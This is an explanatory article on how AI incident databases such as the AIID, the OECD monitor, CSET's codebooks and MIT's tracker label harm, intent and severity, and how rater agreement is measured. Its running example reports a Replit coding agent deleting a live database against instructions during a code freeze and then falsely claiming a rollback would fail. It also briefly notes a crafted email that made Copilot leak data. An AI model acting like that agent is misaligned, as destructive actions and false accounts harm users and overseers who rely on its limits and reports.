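# How AI incident databases classify harm, intent and severity

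## What an incident record says and how its labels are checked

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian or a fraudster cloning a relative's voice to get at someone's savings. Several organisations collect accounts of such events in public databases. As in aviation and cybersecurity, the reasoning is that people who can look up past failures will repeat fewer of them. Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers news stories automatically, and a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses language models to relabel the AIID's records. The European Union and California have also passed laws that require some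 companies to report certain incidents to public authorities.

Most of these schemes classify events by type of harm, and many also by cause, intent and severity. Researchers and regulators then count the labels. The usefulness of these counts depends on how the labels were assigned, which is easiest to see by following one event.

### From an event to a set of labels

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, an AI system that writes and runs code. The agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change live systems. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but that was wrong, and he recovered the data himself.

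The story became public because Lemkin posted about it on social media and journalists picked up the posts. Members of the public can also submit reports to the AIID and AIAAIC. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to report some incidents to authorities, but neither law obliges the authorities to publish the reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that databases built on news capture only a fraction of AI harms and over-represent sudden, dramatic events covered in English.

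An editor then reviews the submission. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) separates a *report* (a source document, which is evidence) from an *incident ID* (the editor's own short account of one event, which several reports may support). Before creating an incident ID, the editor looks for a specific event, a harm or near harm, and a causal role for the AI system. The test for a causal role is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The editor adds any later article or lawsuit about the same event to the existing record. Anyone who pools several databases has to decide thousands of times whether two records describe the same event. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a language model makes these decisions. It is instructed to keep records apart when unsure, because a wrong merge erases an incident,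 which is worse than leaving a duplicate.

The AI Incident Database records the deletion of Lemkin's database as *Incident 1152*. The record has a named editor and five news reports attached. Its title includes the word "reportedly", and the word "alleged" precedes the list of parties. A machine classifier, not an editor, chose the labels for MIT's categories: the cause is "AI", the intent "Unintentional" and the type of risk "lack of capability or robustness". The OECD's monitor has its own entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), with the harm types "Economic/Property" and "Reputational" and an AI-generated justification that mentions "permanent data loss". Fortune's account contradicts that phrase, so a researcher who downloaded only the OECD entry would be wrong about the extent of the harm, though right about its type.

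### What harm, why, and how bad

A classification scheme, or taxonomy, can sort the Replit record by what Lemkin lost, why the agent deleted it, or how bad the loss was. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides the main taxonomies into harm-based and cause-based ones. The harm-based taxonomies include the AI Harm Framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with categories such as financial loss and harm to physical health, and MIT's domain taxonomy, which has seven risk domains. The cause-based taxonomies include MIT's causal taxonomy, which records who or what caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and at what stage it was caused. They also include the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, which covers a system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical fault that led to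 the failure.

The two kinds of taxonomy can describe the same event quite differently. A harm-based taxonomy labels the Replit case property damage, and the label would be the same if a disgruntled employee had used an AI tool to wipe the data. To assign a cause-based label, someone has to choose between explanations. One is that the agent failed to follow an instruction. Another is that Replit had not separated its customers' development databases from their live ones, a safeguard it introduced afterwards.

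The line between harm-based and cause-based schemes is less clear in practice. Sidhu and colleagues count MIT's domain taxonomy as harm-based, but its category "Lack of capability or robustness" describes a reason for failing, not a particular harm. Cause-based schemes also have gaps. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that GMF identifies technical faults, and a convincing deepfake may involve none.

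Severity needs a separate judgement, which can be based on the consequences of an incident or on the system's behaviour. A rater who looks at consequences will rate the Replit deletion as less severe because Lemkin got the data back, but one who looks at behaviour may not, because the agent acted against its instructions whether or not the data were recoverable. Either way, severity grades usually have an order, from minor to grave. Categories of harm and cause mostly don't, and this difference affects how each kind of label can be checked.

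### Did it happen, and is it known to have happened?

Harm is realised if it has happened and potential if it could happen but has not. Whether harm is established or alleged depends on the evidence, and all four combinations occur. People easily confuse the two distinctions, partly because "alleged" and "potential" both sound like "not certain".

The Replit deletion is realised and established. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database.

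Mengesha and colleagues describe wrongful-death lawsuits against chatbot companies, which are an example of realised but alleged harm. The people who died, many of them teenagers, had confided in chatbots, often over thousands of messages. The deaths happened, but the AI's part in them remains an open question. The lawsuits allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to the users' mental health problems.

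An example of potential and established harm comes from Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, who set it beside the Replit case. In June 2025 researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. The weakness was real, and the registry's label is "demonstrated" rather than "realized" because nobody had documented harm to a customer. (Strictly speaking, that is already a statement about evidence. An attack that nobody noticed would get the same label.)

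Harm that is both potential and alleged has the least evidence behind it. Suppose a bank clerk stops a customer from sending money to a caller who sounds like her son. The customer is sure the voice was an AI clone, but no recording exists. No money was sent, and her account is the only evidence that AI was involved.

Potential harm also ranges from near misses, such as the self-driving Uber cars that ran red lights in one early AIID record, to laboratory findings that have never come close to hurting anyone.

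The databases use "potential" to mean different things. In CSET's framework, it means that a harm has not occurred. In GMF, annotators tag a technical cause as "potential" rather than "known" when they are less confident about it, though the harm itself may have occurred. *AI Harmonics* (2025) analyses human annotations of AIAAIC incidents, which have fields for the affected groups and the harm category and a field with the values "actual" and "potential", but no separate field for the strength of the evidence. Merging these columns would confuse whether a harm occurred with how confident an annotator was about its cause.

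The AIID conveys the state of the evidence mostly through wording. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, editors use "allegedly" for claims in a pending lawsuit. If a company admits an event, they state it as fact and hedge only what remains in dispute. They also state formal findings by a court or regulator as fact, but after a settlement without admission, they still describe the wrongdoing as alleged. The editors do not judge the claims themselves.

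The two distinctions do merge in cases of intangible harm. CSET's framework separates tangible harm, which someone can observe as injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, such as a loss of dignity. Paeth and colleagues write that it is inherently hard to know whether an intangible harm definitely occurred or only might have.

### Three senses of intent

"Intentional" can mean three things in an incident record, and the first two concern human intent. A person may have meant the harm, as a fraudster who uses a cloned voice does, even though the cloning software may have worked exactly as its makers designed it. Or a person may have meant the act but not the harm. For example, a lawyer may intend to file a brief that a chatbot drafted without intending to cite non-existent court cases.

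The remaining sense of intent concerns whether the AI system knowingly acted against its instructions. People judge this attributed AI intent from behaviour or transcripts, without claiming that the system is conscious. In the Replit case, part of the evidence is the agent's own output, quoted in a news report attached to the AI Incident Database record: "You told me to always ask permission. And I ignored all of it."

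This is weak evidence. The agent generated the sentence after the damage, and it also gave Lemkin a false account of the rollback, so its statements about itself deserve little trust. A log showing the instruction in the agent's input and the delete command after it would be better evidence, but the agent could still have misread the freeze as not covering that command.

MIT labels the case "Unintentional". According to the AIID page, the intent field records whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. The label is surely right about the people involved, since neither Lemkin nor Replit wanted the database gone, but it doesn't show whether the agent knowingly overrode an instruction. The AIID's editors usually leave their own reading of intent out of the descriptions they write.

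### Why raters disagree, and how to measure it

Two careful people can read the same five news stories and choose different labels. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces such disagreement to the data, the task and the annotator, and all three could cause disagreement about the Replit record. Some coverage stresses the loss and some the recovery. A scheme's instructions may not specify whether a loss counts once the owner has reversed it. A rater who has run a company database may find the episode more alarming than one who has not.

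*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) makes a more practical distinction between errors, where an annotator did not follow the instructions, and ambiguity, where the instructions do not determine an answer. Retraining annotators can fix errors but not ambiguity, which calls for better instructions. Better instructions have limits too. CSET's team repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and procedures, and Paeth and colleagues report that this reduced the variation between annotators without removing it.

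Measuring disagreement requires raters who work independently. Kumar and colleagues had a second person check all 487 records in their registry, but that person could see the first set of labels, so they rightly publish no agreement score. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, two coders labelled a random 150 incidents before discussing any of them. Their agreement was acceptable on the category of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. News reports tend to give more detail about who was hurt than about technical causes, which may explain the difference. Labels produced by language models are usually checked against human judgement. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared each model's labels with those of two experts, who had labelled incidents separately and then settled their differences.

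The simplest measure is exact match, the share of incidents on which two raters chose the same category. It suits labels that have no order. On a severity scale it throws information away, because a 2 against a 3 counts the same as a 1 against a 4. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) repairs this, and also corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}$$

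Here *k* is the number of grades, and *O*<sub>ij</sub> is the share of incidents that the first rater graded *i* and the second graded *j*. *E*<sub>ij</sub> is the share expected by chance, which is the proportion of incidents the first rater graded *i* multiplied by the proportion the second graded *j*. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024) compares this to each rater rolling a loaded die whose sides come up as often as that rater uses each grade. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

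On a scale from 1 to 5, a disagreement between grades 1 and 4 has a weight of 9/16 and one between grades 2 and 3 has a weight of 1/16, so the first counts nine times as much. Suppose two raters grade the same ten incidents, each using every grade twice, and they agree on eight. The weighted disagreement expected by chance is 0.25.

- If the two mismatches are a 2 against a 3 and a 3 against a 2, the observed disagreement is 0.2 × 1/16 = 0.0125, and QWK is 1 − 0.0125/0.25 = 0.95.
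- If they are a 1 against a 4 and a 4 against a 1, the observed disagreement is 0.2 × 9/16 = 0.1125, and QWK falls to 0.55.

Exact match is 80% both times.

QWK's worst quirk is that it can be very low even when raters nearly agree, if almost all incidents get the same grade. If two raters each give nine of the ten incidents a 1 and the remaining one a 2, but pick different incidents for the 2, they still match exactly on 80% of incidents and differ by only one grade on the other two. Yet QWK is −0.11, because it corrects for chance, and raters who almost always give a 1 would agree nearly all the time by chance. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes this sensitivity to how common each category is, and *Exposía* (2026) reports weighted agreement without the chance correction for the same reason. In this example, that figure would be 0.99. Severity ratings are prone to this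 problem because MIT's tracker rates each incident on ten kinds of harm, and most incidents probably do serious damage on only a few of them.

Squaring the differences also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which is hard to defend if 4 is an injury and 5 a death. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyses MIT's severity ratings, uses their order but does not assume equal steps. MIT's team follows the convention of calling agreement scores of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but *The impact of grey zones on the accuracy of agreement measures* advises against using the same bands for every weighting. In the 1-against-4 example, the same ten pairs of ratings score 0.55 with squared distances and about 0.63 with plain ones, so the choice of weighting moves them from "moderate" to "substantial".

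A high agreement score does not make a label correct. For example, two raters who had read only the OECD monitor's justification would both wrongly conclude that Lemkin's data were permanently lost.

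## The AI Incident Database and the CSET harm framework

The AI Incident Database, which holds the Replit record, opened to the public in November 2020. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative (RAIC) maintains it. Paeth and colleagues explain that its model came from cybersecurity, where the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme gives each reported software flaw a single identifier so that companies, researchers and governments can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Sean McGregor's 2021 paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, gives the database's purpose in its title.

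In 2024 the database held a little over 750 incidents, supported by more than 3,000 reports. By September 2026 the newest incident on its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was number 1697, and the newest report was number 7977. The true totals are somewhat lower than these serial numbers, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates and some reports describe a risk but no incident. The database covers more harms than incidents. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, notes that some records cover a single documented harm, while others cover a string of related events that journalists had already joined into one story.

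### What gets in

The editors count an event as an incident if it allegedly harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment and an AI system is implicated. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, an event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a worker cutting the power to a robot that was behaving dangerously. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't count, because the safeguard was built into the system.

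Harm need not be severe to qualify. A legal brief with invented citations qualifies because it burdens the court, even if the lawyer later corrects it. Thousands of complaints about a chatbot outage do not qualify unless the outage had a further consequence, such as interrupting emergency care.

The database puts risks that have not yet led to an event in a separate category, the *issue*. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain that the category was needed because, after two years, reports describing a danger without an occurrence had piled up in the review queue. These reports did not fit the definition of an incident, which the paper calls "eventy". A paper showing that a class of models is open to a theoretical attack is an issue. If an attacker then uses the weakness against a real target, the editors can open an incident. Paeth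 and colleagues planned to align issues with what the OECD calls hazards.

### Where one incident ends

If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, editors add follow-ups, such as a regulator's investigation, to the existing record. If another robotaxi blocks another ambulance, editors may file this new event as a *variant* of the first, provided that the same system caused similar harm for similar reasons. When editors don't know which system was involved, Atherton and McGregor recommend linking the events more loosely, as "related incidents".

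Variants exist because AI products fail repeatedly in the same way. A chatbot with millions of users will mislead thousands of them even if it rarely invents facts, and editors will not write a separate record for each case. Sometimes the sources also make separate records impossible. Paeth and colleagues mention a record about an American safety regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. The reporting groups the crashes together, so editors cannot tell them apart.

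The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is an even harder case. An algorithm helped the tax authority wrongly accuse thousands of families of fraud. It is unclear when the faulty component came into use, and also when the harm ended, because the accusations left families in debt and many children went into foster care. The AIID records all of this as one incident, Incident 101, but one record per family would also have been defensible. Incident counts for different years or countries therefore depend partly on decisions like this one, and on how editors date incidents. Editors use the date of the harmful event if they can find it, otherwise the date harm first occurred, and as a last resort the date a source appeared.

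For disinformation campaigns, the current guide lets editors create a record for the whole operation and another for any episode within it that has, say, its own date or victim. This makes both easier to find, but a researcher who adds up the records will count the episode twice.

The rules for harm to society as a whole seem to have tightened. Incident 348 concerns a finding that YouTube's recommendation system disproportionately showed election-fraud content to the users who most doubted the 2020 American election. Paeth and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether any single viewer was harmed, but say the AIID chooses to include such cases. Under the 2026 guide, though, a study that reports a pattern without identifiable events is an issue, which does not count as an incident. An editor who received the YouTube finding today would probably file it as an issue.

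### What "alleged" achieves, and what it costs

Because the definition covers alleged harm, editors can open a record on the day someone files a lawsuit, without waiting years for a verdict or deciding for themselves whether a chatbot contributed to a death. A rule that required proven harm would leave out many of the cases researchers most want to study. It would also favour companies that settle out of court, whose cases may never produce a finding.

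The incident form has no field for the strength of the evidence, which makes it hard for users to pick out established facts. The word "alleged" in front of "developer" and "deployer" doesn't help, because it is part of the field's name and appears on every record, even when the company has admitted everything. The hedges in the titles are also an unreliable filter. Incident 1697 concerns a former police officer in California who tracked a woman's movements. Its title includes "Reportedly", although its source is a prosecutor's announcement of a guilty plea. The title of Incident 1690, about a police lieutenant in Kansas, has no hedge, although the report displayed with it on the front page is about an arrest. The hedge in the California title may cover only the question of which surveillance system the officer used, and other reports may settle the Kansas case, but users couldn't learn this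 by searching a spreadsheet for "allegedly".

Atherton and McGregor therefore tell researchers to read the attached reports and separate allegations, admissions and official findings themselves. This is feasible for fifty incidents but would take a lot of work for 1,600. The evidence can also change after researchers download the data. Editors may reclassify or remove a record if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, so a study should give the date of the copy it used.

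### CSET's test for an AI harm

CSET wanted to extract comparable data from these uneven records. In the framework that Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, set out, an AI harm has four elements, and all of them must be present:

1. an entity, which can be a person, an organisation, a place, a thing or the natural environment;
2. a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced;
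3. a direct link between the harm and the behaviour of the system;
4. an AI system.

Hoffmann and Frase use real cases to show that an incident is not an AI harm if a single element is missing. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi crashed into a wall. The train used AI and the crash caused damage, but staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check, so there is no link between the AI and the damage. For decades, a formula for estimating kidney function underestimated the risk to Black patients. The formula is clearly linked to the harm, but it is not an AI system. The 2018 case in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona has every element, because the car's model was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised the victim late.

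The next step is to decide whether the harm is tangible. CSET sets a low threshold, counting even scraped skin as an injury. A third party can check tangible harm afterwards, unlike intangible harm. Hoffmann and Frase's example of intangible harm is a child who sees a violent video on YouTube. An onlooker might see the video and the child's tears, but the harm could occur without tears or with nobody else in the room. One event can involve both kinds of harm. The Dutch families lost money, which is tangible, and the model treated a second nationality as a risk factor, which is intangible.

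Tangible harms then get a grade for how close they came to happening. Suppose a self-driving car fails to recognise a red light when the sun is at a certain angle:

- If it runs the light and injures a pedestrian, that is a *harm event*.
- If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a *near miss*. Harm was imminent, and only luck or an unusual intervention prevented it.
- If the junction is empty, it is a *harm issue* without imminent danger, since the same fault could plausibly hurt someone another day.

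CSET and the AIID use some of the same terms differently. CSET classifies a near miss as a type of issue, while the AIID classifies it as an incident, which by definition is not an issue. Merging the two sets of labels by name will therefore misclassify near misses, such as the pedestrian who jumped clear.

CSET does not grade intangible harms this way. Hoffmann and Frase found it too hard to distinguish harms that occurred from those that only might have, partly because news reports rarely contain enough detail. For intangible harms, they also require only that the affected group can be characterised, whereas a tangible harm needs a specific, identifiable victim. In one of their examples, Google searches for Black-identifying names brought up advertisements for criminal-record checks more often than searches for white-identifying names did, and race defines the affected group.

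### Two codebooks

CSET labelled incidents with two successive codebooks. It created the first in 2021 and applied it to 100 incidents, and the experience shaped the framework and the second codebook. The first has an overall severity grade. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives these options, with the number of incidents at each:

- *Negligible* (46): minor inconvenience or expense, easy to remedy.
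- *Minor* (19): limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties.
- *Moderate* (12): injuries but no deaths, or a material effect on financial, property, social or political interests or on civil liberties.
- *Severe* (6): a small number of people gravely injured or killed, or significant disruption of such interests at a regional or national scale at least.
- *Critical* (no count shown): many people killed, or serious disruption at a national or global scale.
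- *Unclear/unknown* (16).

From *Minor* upwards, each definition also covers harm that nearly occurred, so a crash that kills one person and a crash that almost does are both "severe". A separate field, "Harm nearly missed?", is meant to distinguish them. The annotators chose "harm caused" for 41 incidents, "near miss" for 15 and "unclear/unknown" for 44, so in almost half the cases it is unclear whether the harm being graded happened.

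Annotators recorded a loss of life in eight incidents, but subtracting the lower grades and the unclear cases from 100 leaves only seven incidents graded "severe" or higher. An incident in which the AI system killed someone is by definition at least "severe", so at least one of the eight must have been given a lower grade or marked "unclear". Perhaps the annotators doubted that the system had caused the death. A single overall grade doesn't show whether they were unsure about the harm, its cause or the size of the damage.

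The second codebook, set out field by field on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page, separates these doubts. Annotators first record whether tangible harm occurred, regardless of whether AI was involved. They then answer separately whether the incident involved an AI system, whether the technology had a clear link to the outcome, and whether a specific victim exists, before combining the answers into an "AI tangible harm level". They choose "maybe" if they can't tell whether a system is AI or ordinary automation, or if the link is unclear. On discrimination, they may answer "yes" only with clear evidence, and choose "unsure" if accounts conflict. An annotator who picks "unclear" for the final harm level, or leaves it blank, must explain why in a note. The wrongful-death lawsuits against chatbot companies would get a definite "yes" on harm and a "maybe" on the link, which describes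 the evidence much better than "unclear" severity does.

The second codebook has no overall severity grade. Annotators do record some information about severity by counting deaths and injuries, whereas under the first codebook they recorded only whether anyone had died. But a severed limb and a scraped elbow each count as one injury. Hoffmann and Frase planned to add severity and spread in a later version, and said that research on how to measure them was still under way, especially for intangible harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* later based its severity scores on CSET's categories.

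The second codebook also dropped psychological harm, which had been the second most common type in the first, with 18 incidents. It replaced it with three "special interest" intangible harms: detrimental content such as misinformation and hate speech, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase chose these because they came up often, mattered to policymakers and were relatively easy to assess. Choosing harms that are easier to assess is understandable, since the project aimed to reduce disagreement between annotators. It also means that the resulting data contain little information about emotional harm from chatbots, which became a prominent subject soon afterwards.

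The meaning of the intent field changed between the two versions. In the first, annotators chose among "deliberate or expected" (4 incidents), "accident" (72) and "unclear" (24), based on whether the *system* had acted as at least one of the people responsible for it expected. A recommendation engine that worked as planned but harmed people in a way nobody foresaw would therefore count as "deliberate or expected", as would a deliberate fraud.

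In the second codebook, annotators instead answer whether anyone intentionally developed or deployed the AI "to perform the harm". They can answer that nobody designed the system to do harm, that someone did and the intended harm occurred, or that someone did and a different harm occurred. This is closer to the ordinary sense of human intent. Misuse is still hard to classify, because the question covers systems "developed or deployed" for harm, while the definition beneath it covers only systems designed for it. A fraudster who clones a voice with an ordinary commercial tool has deployed it to do harm, but its makers didn't design it for that, so two careful annotators could reasonably give opposite answers.

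Hoffmann's later work removes this ambiguity. She divides intentional harm into harm by design (the developer intends it), misuse (only the user intends it), and attacks on AI systems. Unintentional harm covers AI failures, failures of human oversight, and what she calls integration harm, the unintended consequence of deploying a system in a given setting. She acknowledges that intent is a spectrum that includes negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm. Outsiders rarely know enough about a company's internal decisions to judge such cases, so she treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This convention is reasonable for choosing safeguards but poor for estimating how often harm is accidental, because a case with no evidence about intent gets the same label as a case with good evidence of an accident.

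### "Known" and "potential" causes

The revision also removed the field for technical causes. In the first codebook, annotators could attribute a failure to "specification" (the system's behaviour did not match its designers' or operators' true intentions), "robustness" (the system became unsafe because of its environment or inputs) or "assurance" (nobody could adequately monitor or control it). CSET probably dropped the field because, as Hoffmann and Frase observe, developers rarely publish the technical details that an annotator would need.

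Other contributors apply the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) to the same database. GMF handles the shortage of detail by letting experts infer what is missing. Annotators first identify the system's goal, which is nearly always known, then the technology, which can often be identified from public reports, and finally the technical failure, which usually takes expert judgement. They label each answer "known" or "potential" and save their reasoning and the passage they relied on.

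An annotator who labels a cause "potential" proposes a specific explanation, which a later reader with better evidence can upgrade to "known" or reject. CSET's "maybe" only leaves a question open, so "potential" is more useful for research on why systems fail, as long as researchers count potential and known causes separately. The method is harder to apply to long episodes like the Dutch one, in which the developers may have changed the system several times and each version may have failed for its own reasons.

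Paeth and colleagues conclude from both taxonomies that this work will always involve uncertainty. Some facts exist but are unavailable to outsiders, such as the configuration of a company's model. Others are permanently lost because the system never logged them or somebody destroyed the logs. Even the company can't look up whether a harm would have happened without the AI system, because that depends on events that never took place. A legal duty to report would make more facts available, but it would not recover the lost ones. Paeth and colleagues add that the same uncertainty has not stopped incident reporting in aviation or cybersecurity.

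### How the labelling worked, and why it stopped

For the second codebook, two CSET annotators classified each incident independently. Colleagues then reviewed the annotations and checked a random selection before publication. The codebook starts with domain questions, such as whether the incident took place in the entertainment industry or during a controlled test, partly to focus annotators on the same details. Some disagreement remained. Paeth and colleagues think this was partly because the annotators had different cultural and personal backgrounds.

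CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, according to a note later added to the taxonomy's online repository (CSET, 2023). Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET labels in the database and 188 with GMF labels. The difference between the two CSET totals may be annotations that had not yet passed review. CSET writes in the note that annotation "has been discontinued" but gives no reason. One guess is cost, since each incident needed two trained people and a reviewer, and the database kept growing.

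The existing labels still show how much the definition of harm matters. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* compare all the annotated incidents with those that meet CSET's definition of an AI harm. Applying the definition reduces the count from 16 incidents to 14 in law enforcement, from 35 to 19 in arts, entertainment and recreation, and from 15 to 6 in education. Education is just behind law enforcement in the first count but far behind it in the second. Neither count shows how common such harms are in the world, because CSET did not choose its incidents at random. For this reason, Hoffmann checked her six mechanisms against a new random set of 200 incidents, though even a random sample of the AIID reflects which incidents the news media choose to cover.

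The AI Incident Database (AIID) displays several sets of labels without reconciling them. Its *List of taxonomies* shows three in use, from CSET, GMF and MIT, and makes each contributor responsible for its own. This is a useful arrangement because people who disagree about what harm is can label the same events, and readers can see where they differ. But coverage is uneven, partly because CSET stopped work a year before the Replit deletion, so that record could get MIT's machine-made labels but no CSET annotation. Filtering the database by a CSET category silently omits every incident that CSET didn't label.

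Under the AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), RAIC prefers new taxonomies already applied across the relevant records, and contributors who intend to keep labelling new incidents. Definitions should also be clear enough to resolve disputes over classification.

### A disputed case, field by field

Hoffmann and Frase cite Incident 80 as a case where reasonable people disagree about whether harm occurred. In October 2020 a Scottish football club broadcast a match with a camera that used AI to follow the ball. The camera repeatedly mistook a referee's bald head for the ball, and viewers missed much of the action. Some people see an inconvenience, while others would say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress and therefore harm.

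The answers below apply the published rules to the facts as Hoffmann and Frase give them. They are not the labels CSET's annotators chose.

| Field | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First codebook: severity | Negligible | A minor inconvenience |
| First codebook: harm or near miss | "Harm caused" or "unclear/unknown" | Depends on whether distress occurred and counts |
| First codebook: harm type | Psychological, or none | Same dispute |
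| First codebook: intent | Accident | The camera behaved in a way nobody expected |
| Second codebook: domain with physical objects | No | The camera films objects but does not change them |
| Second codebook: entertainment industry | Yes | A sports broadcast |
| Second codebook: tangible harm | None | No reported injury, damage or loss of money |
| Second codebook: AI system | Yes | The system recognised and followed objects by itself |
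| Second codebook: link to the outcome | Yes | Viewers would have seen the match if the camera had followed the ball |
| Second codebook: identifiable entity | Yes | The club and the referee |
| Second codebook: special-interest intangible harm | No | No detrimental content or rights violation, and baldness is not on the list of protected characteristics |
| Second codebook: intent | Not designed to do harm | The club wanted to show the match |
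| GMF: goal | Known | Automatic filming of the match |
| GMF: technical failure | Confusion of head and ball known, deeper cause potential | Too few bald heads in the training images is plausible but unconfirmed |

Two annotators who disagree about the referee's feelings will disagree in two fields of the first codebook. They will probably agree in every field of the second, but only because it dropped the field for emotional distress. An agreement score would rise between versions although nobody had settled whether the referee or the fans came to harm. If the story broke today, it might not get a record, since Atherton and McGregor tell editors that a user's annoyance does not by itself amount to harm.

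## The MIT AI Incident Tracker: intent labels and severity scores

After CSET stopped annotating incidents, Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, used a language model for similar work, which it could do for the whole database. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) expects there to be too many reports for people to label, and adds that a model can relabel old records whenever a taxonomy changes. The tool became the AI Incident Tracker. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it covers 1,600 incidents, and Arcola AI runs the labelling.

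### How the model labels a record

The early 2025 version sent each incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice. In the first call the model read the reports, wrote a summary, listed the harms and chose labels for domain and cause. In the second it saw only the list of harms and rated the severity of each. Mylius withheld the reports' commentary because it had contributed to wrong scores. The second call therefore can't correct the first, so a harm left off the list never gets a proper score.

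The model also writes a short justification for every label and rates its confidence in the analysis. In June 2025, according to a release note from the AI Incident Tracker (2025), the developers added fields for ambiguities and alternative interpretations, which make it easier to find records that a person should check. They also relabelled the whole dataset so that old and new incidents would be comparable.

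The tracker's categories come from a study of risks rather than incidents. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) set out to reconcile the many published lists of AI risks. Their collection has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They sort the risks by cause and by domain, with seven domains divided into 24 subdomains. The counts below are from the tracker's export of 10 June 2026, which *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* describes.

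| Domain | Examples | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment of a group, exposure to violent content | 243 |
| 2. Privacy and security | Leaked personal data, attacks on AI systems | 112 |
| 3. Misinformation | False information that a system spreads inadvertently | 196 |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Fraud, cyberattacks, influence campaigns | 567 |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance on chatbots, loss of autonomy | 42 |
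| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Worse jobs, concentration of power, energy use | 24 |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | Unreliable systems, AI pursuing its own goals | 314 |

The domains overlap. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, fits both misinformation and misuse, but the model can assign only one. The 196 incidents classified as misinformation therefore don't include every incident in which false information did harm.

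### Whose goal, and who expected what

The causal taxonomy has three fields, which Slattery and colleagues adapted from an earlier scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

| Field | Value | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A human decision or action causes the risk |
| | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes it |
| | Other | It arises from humans and AI interacting, or the source leaves the cause unclear |
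| Intent | Intentional | It stems from "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" |
| | Unintentional | It stems from "an unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal" |
| | Other | The source presents the risk "without clearly specifying the intentionality" |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | It arises before anyone uses the AI |
| | Post-deployment | It occurs once the AI is trained and in use |
| | Other | It occurs in both phases, or the time is unspecified |

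The definitions of intent don't specify whose goal counts. They also depend on whether someone expected the outcome, which is different from wanting it.

Neither gap is a problem when a fraudster clones a relative's voice. The fraudster wants money and expects the victim to lose it, so the intent is "intentional". The timing is "post-deployment". The entity is less obvious. It should be "human" because a person decided to commit the fraud, but the fuller definition also attributes a risk to AI when a system generates harmful content, as the cloning software did.

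This ambiguity may explain why the model labelled many incidents as both caused by "AI" and "intentional". The AI Incident Database shows MIT labels for 988 incidents. The model labelled 416 of them intentional, but it chose "human" as the cause for only 281 and "other" for 8, so at least 127 must have both labels. A researcher might use these incidents as a sample of AI systems that knowingly defied instructions, but many of them probably involve deepfakes instead.

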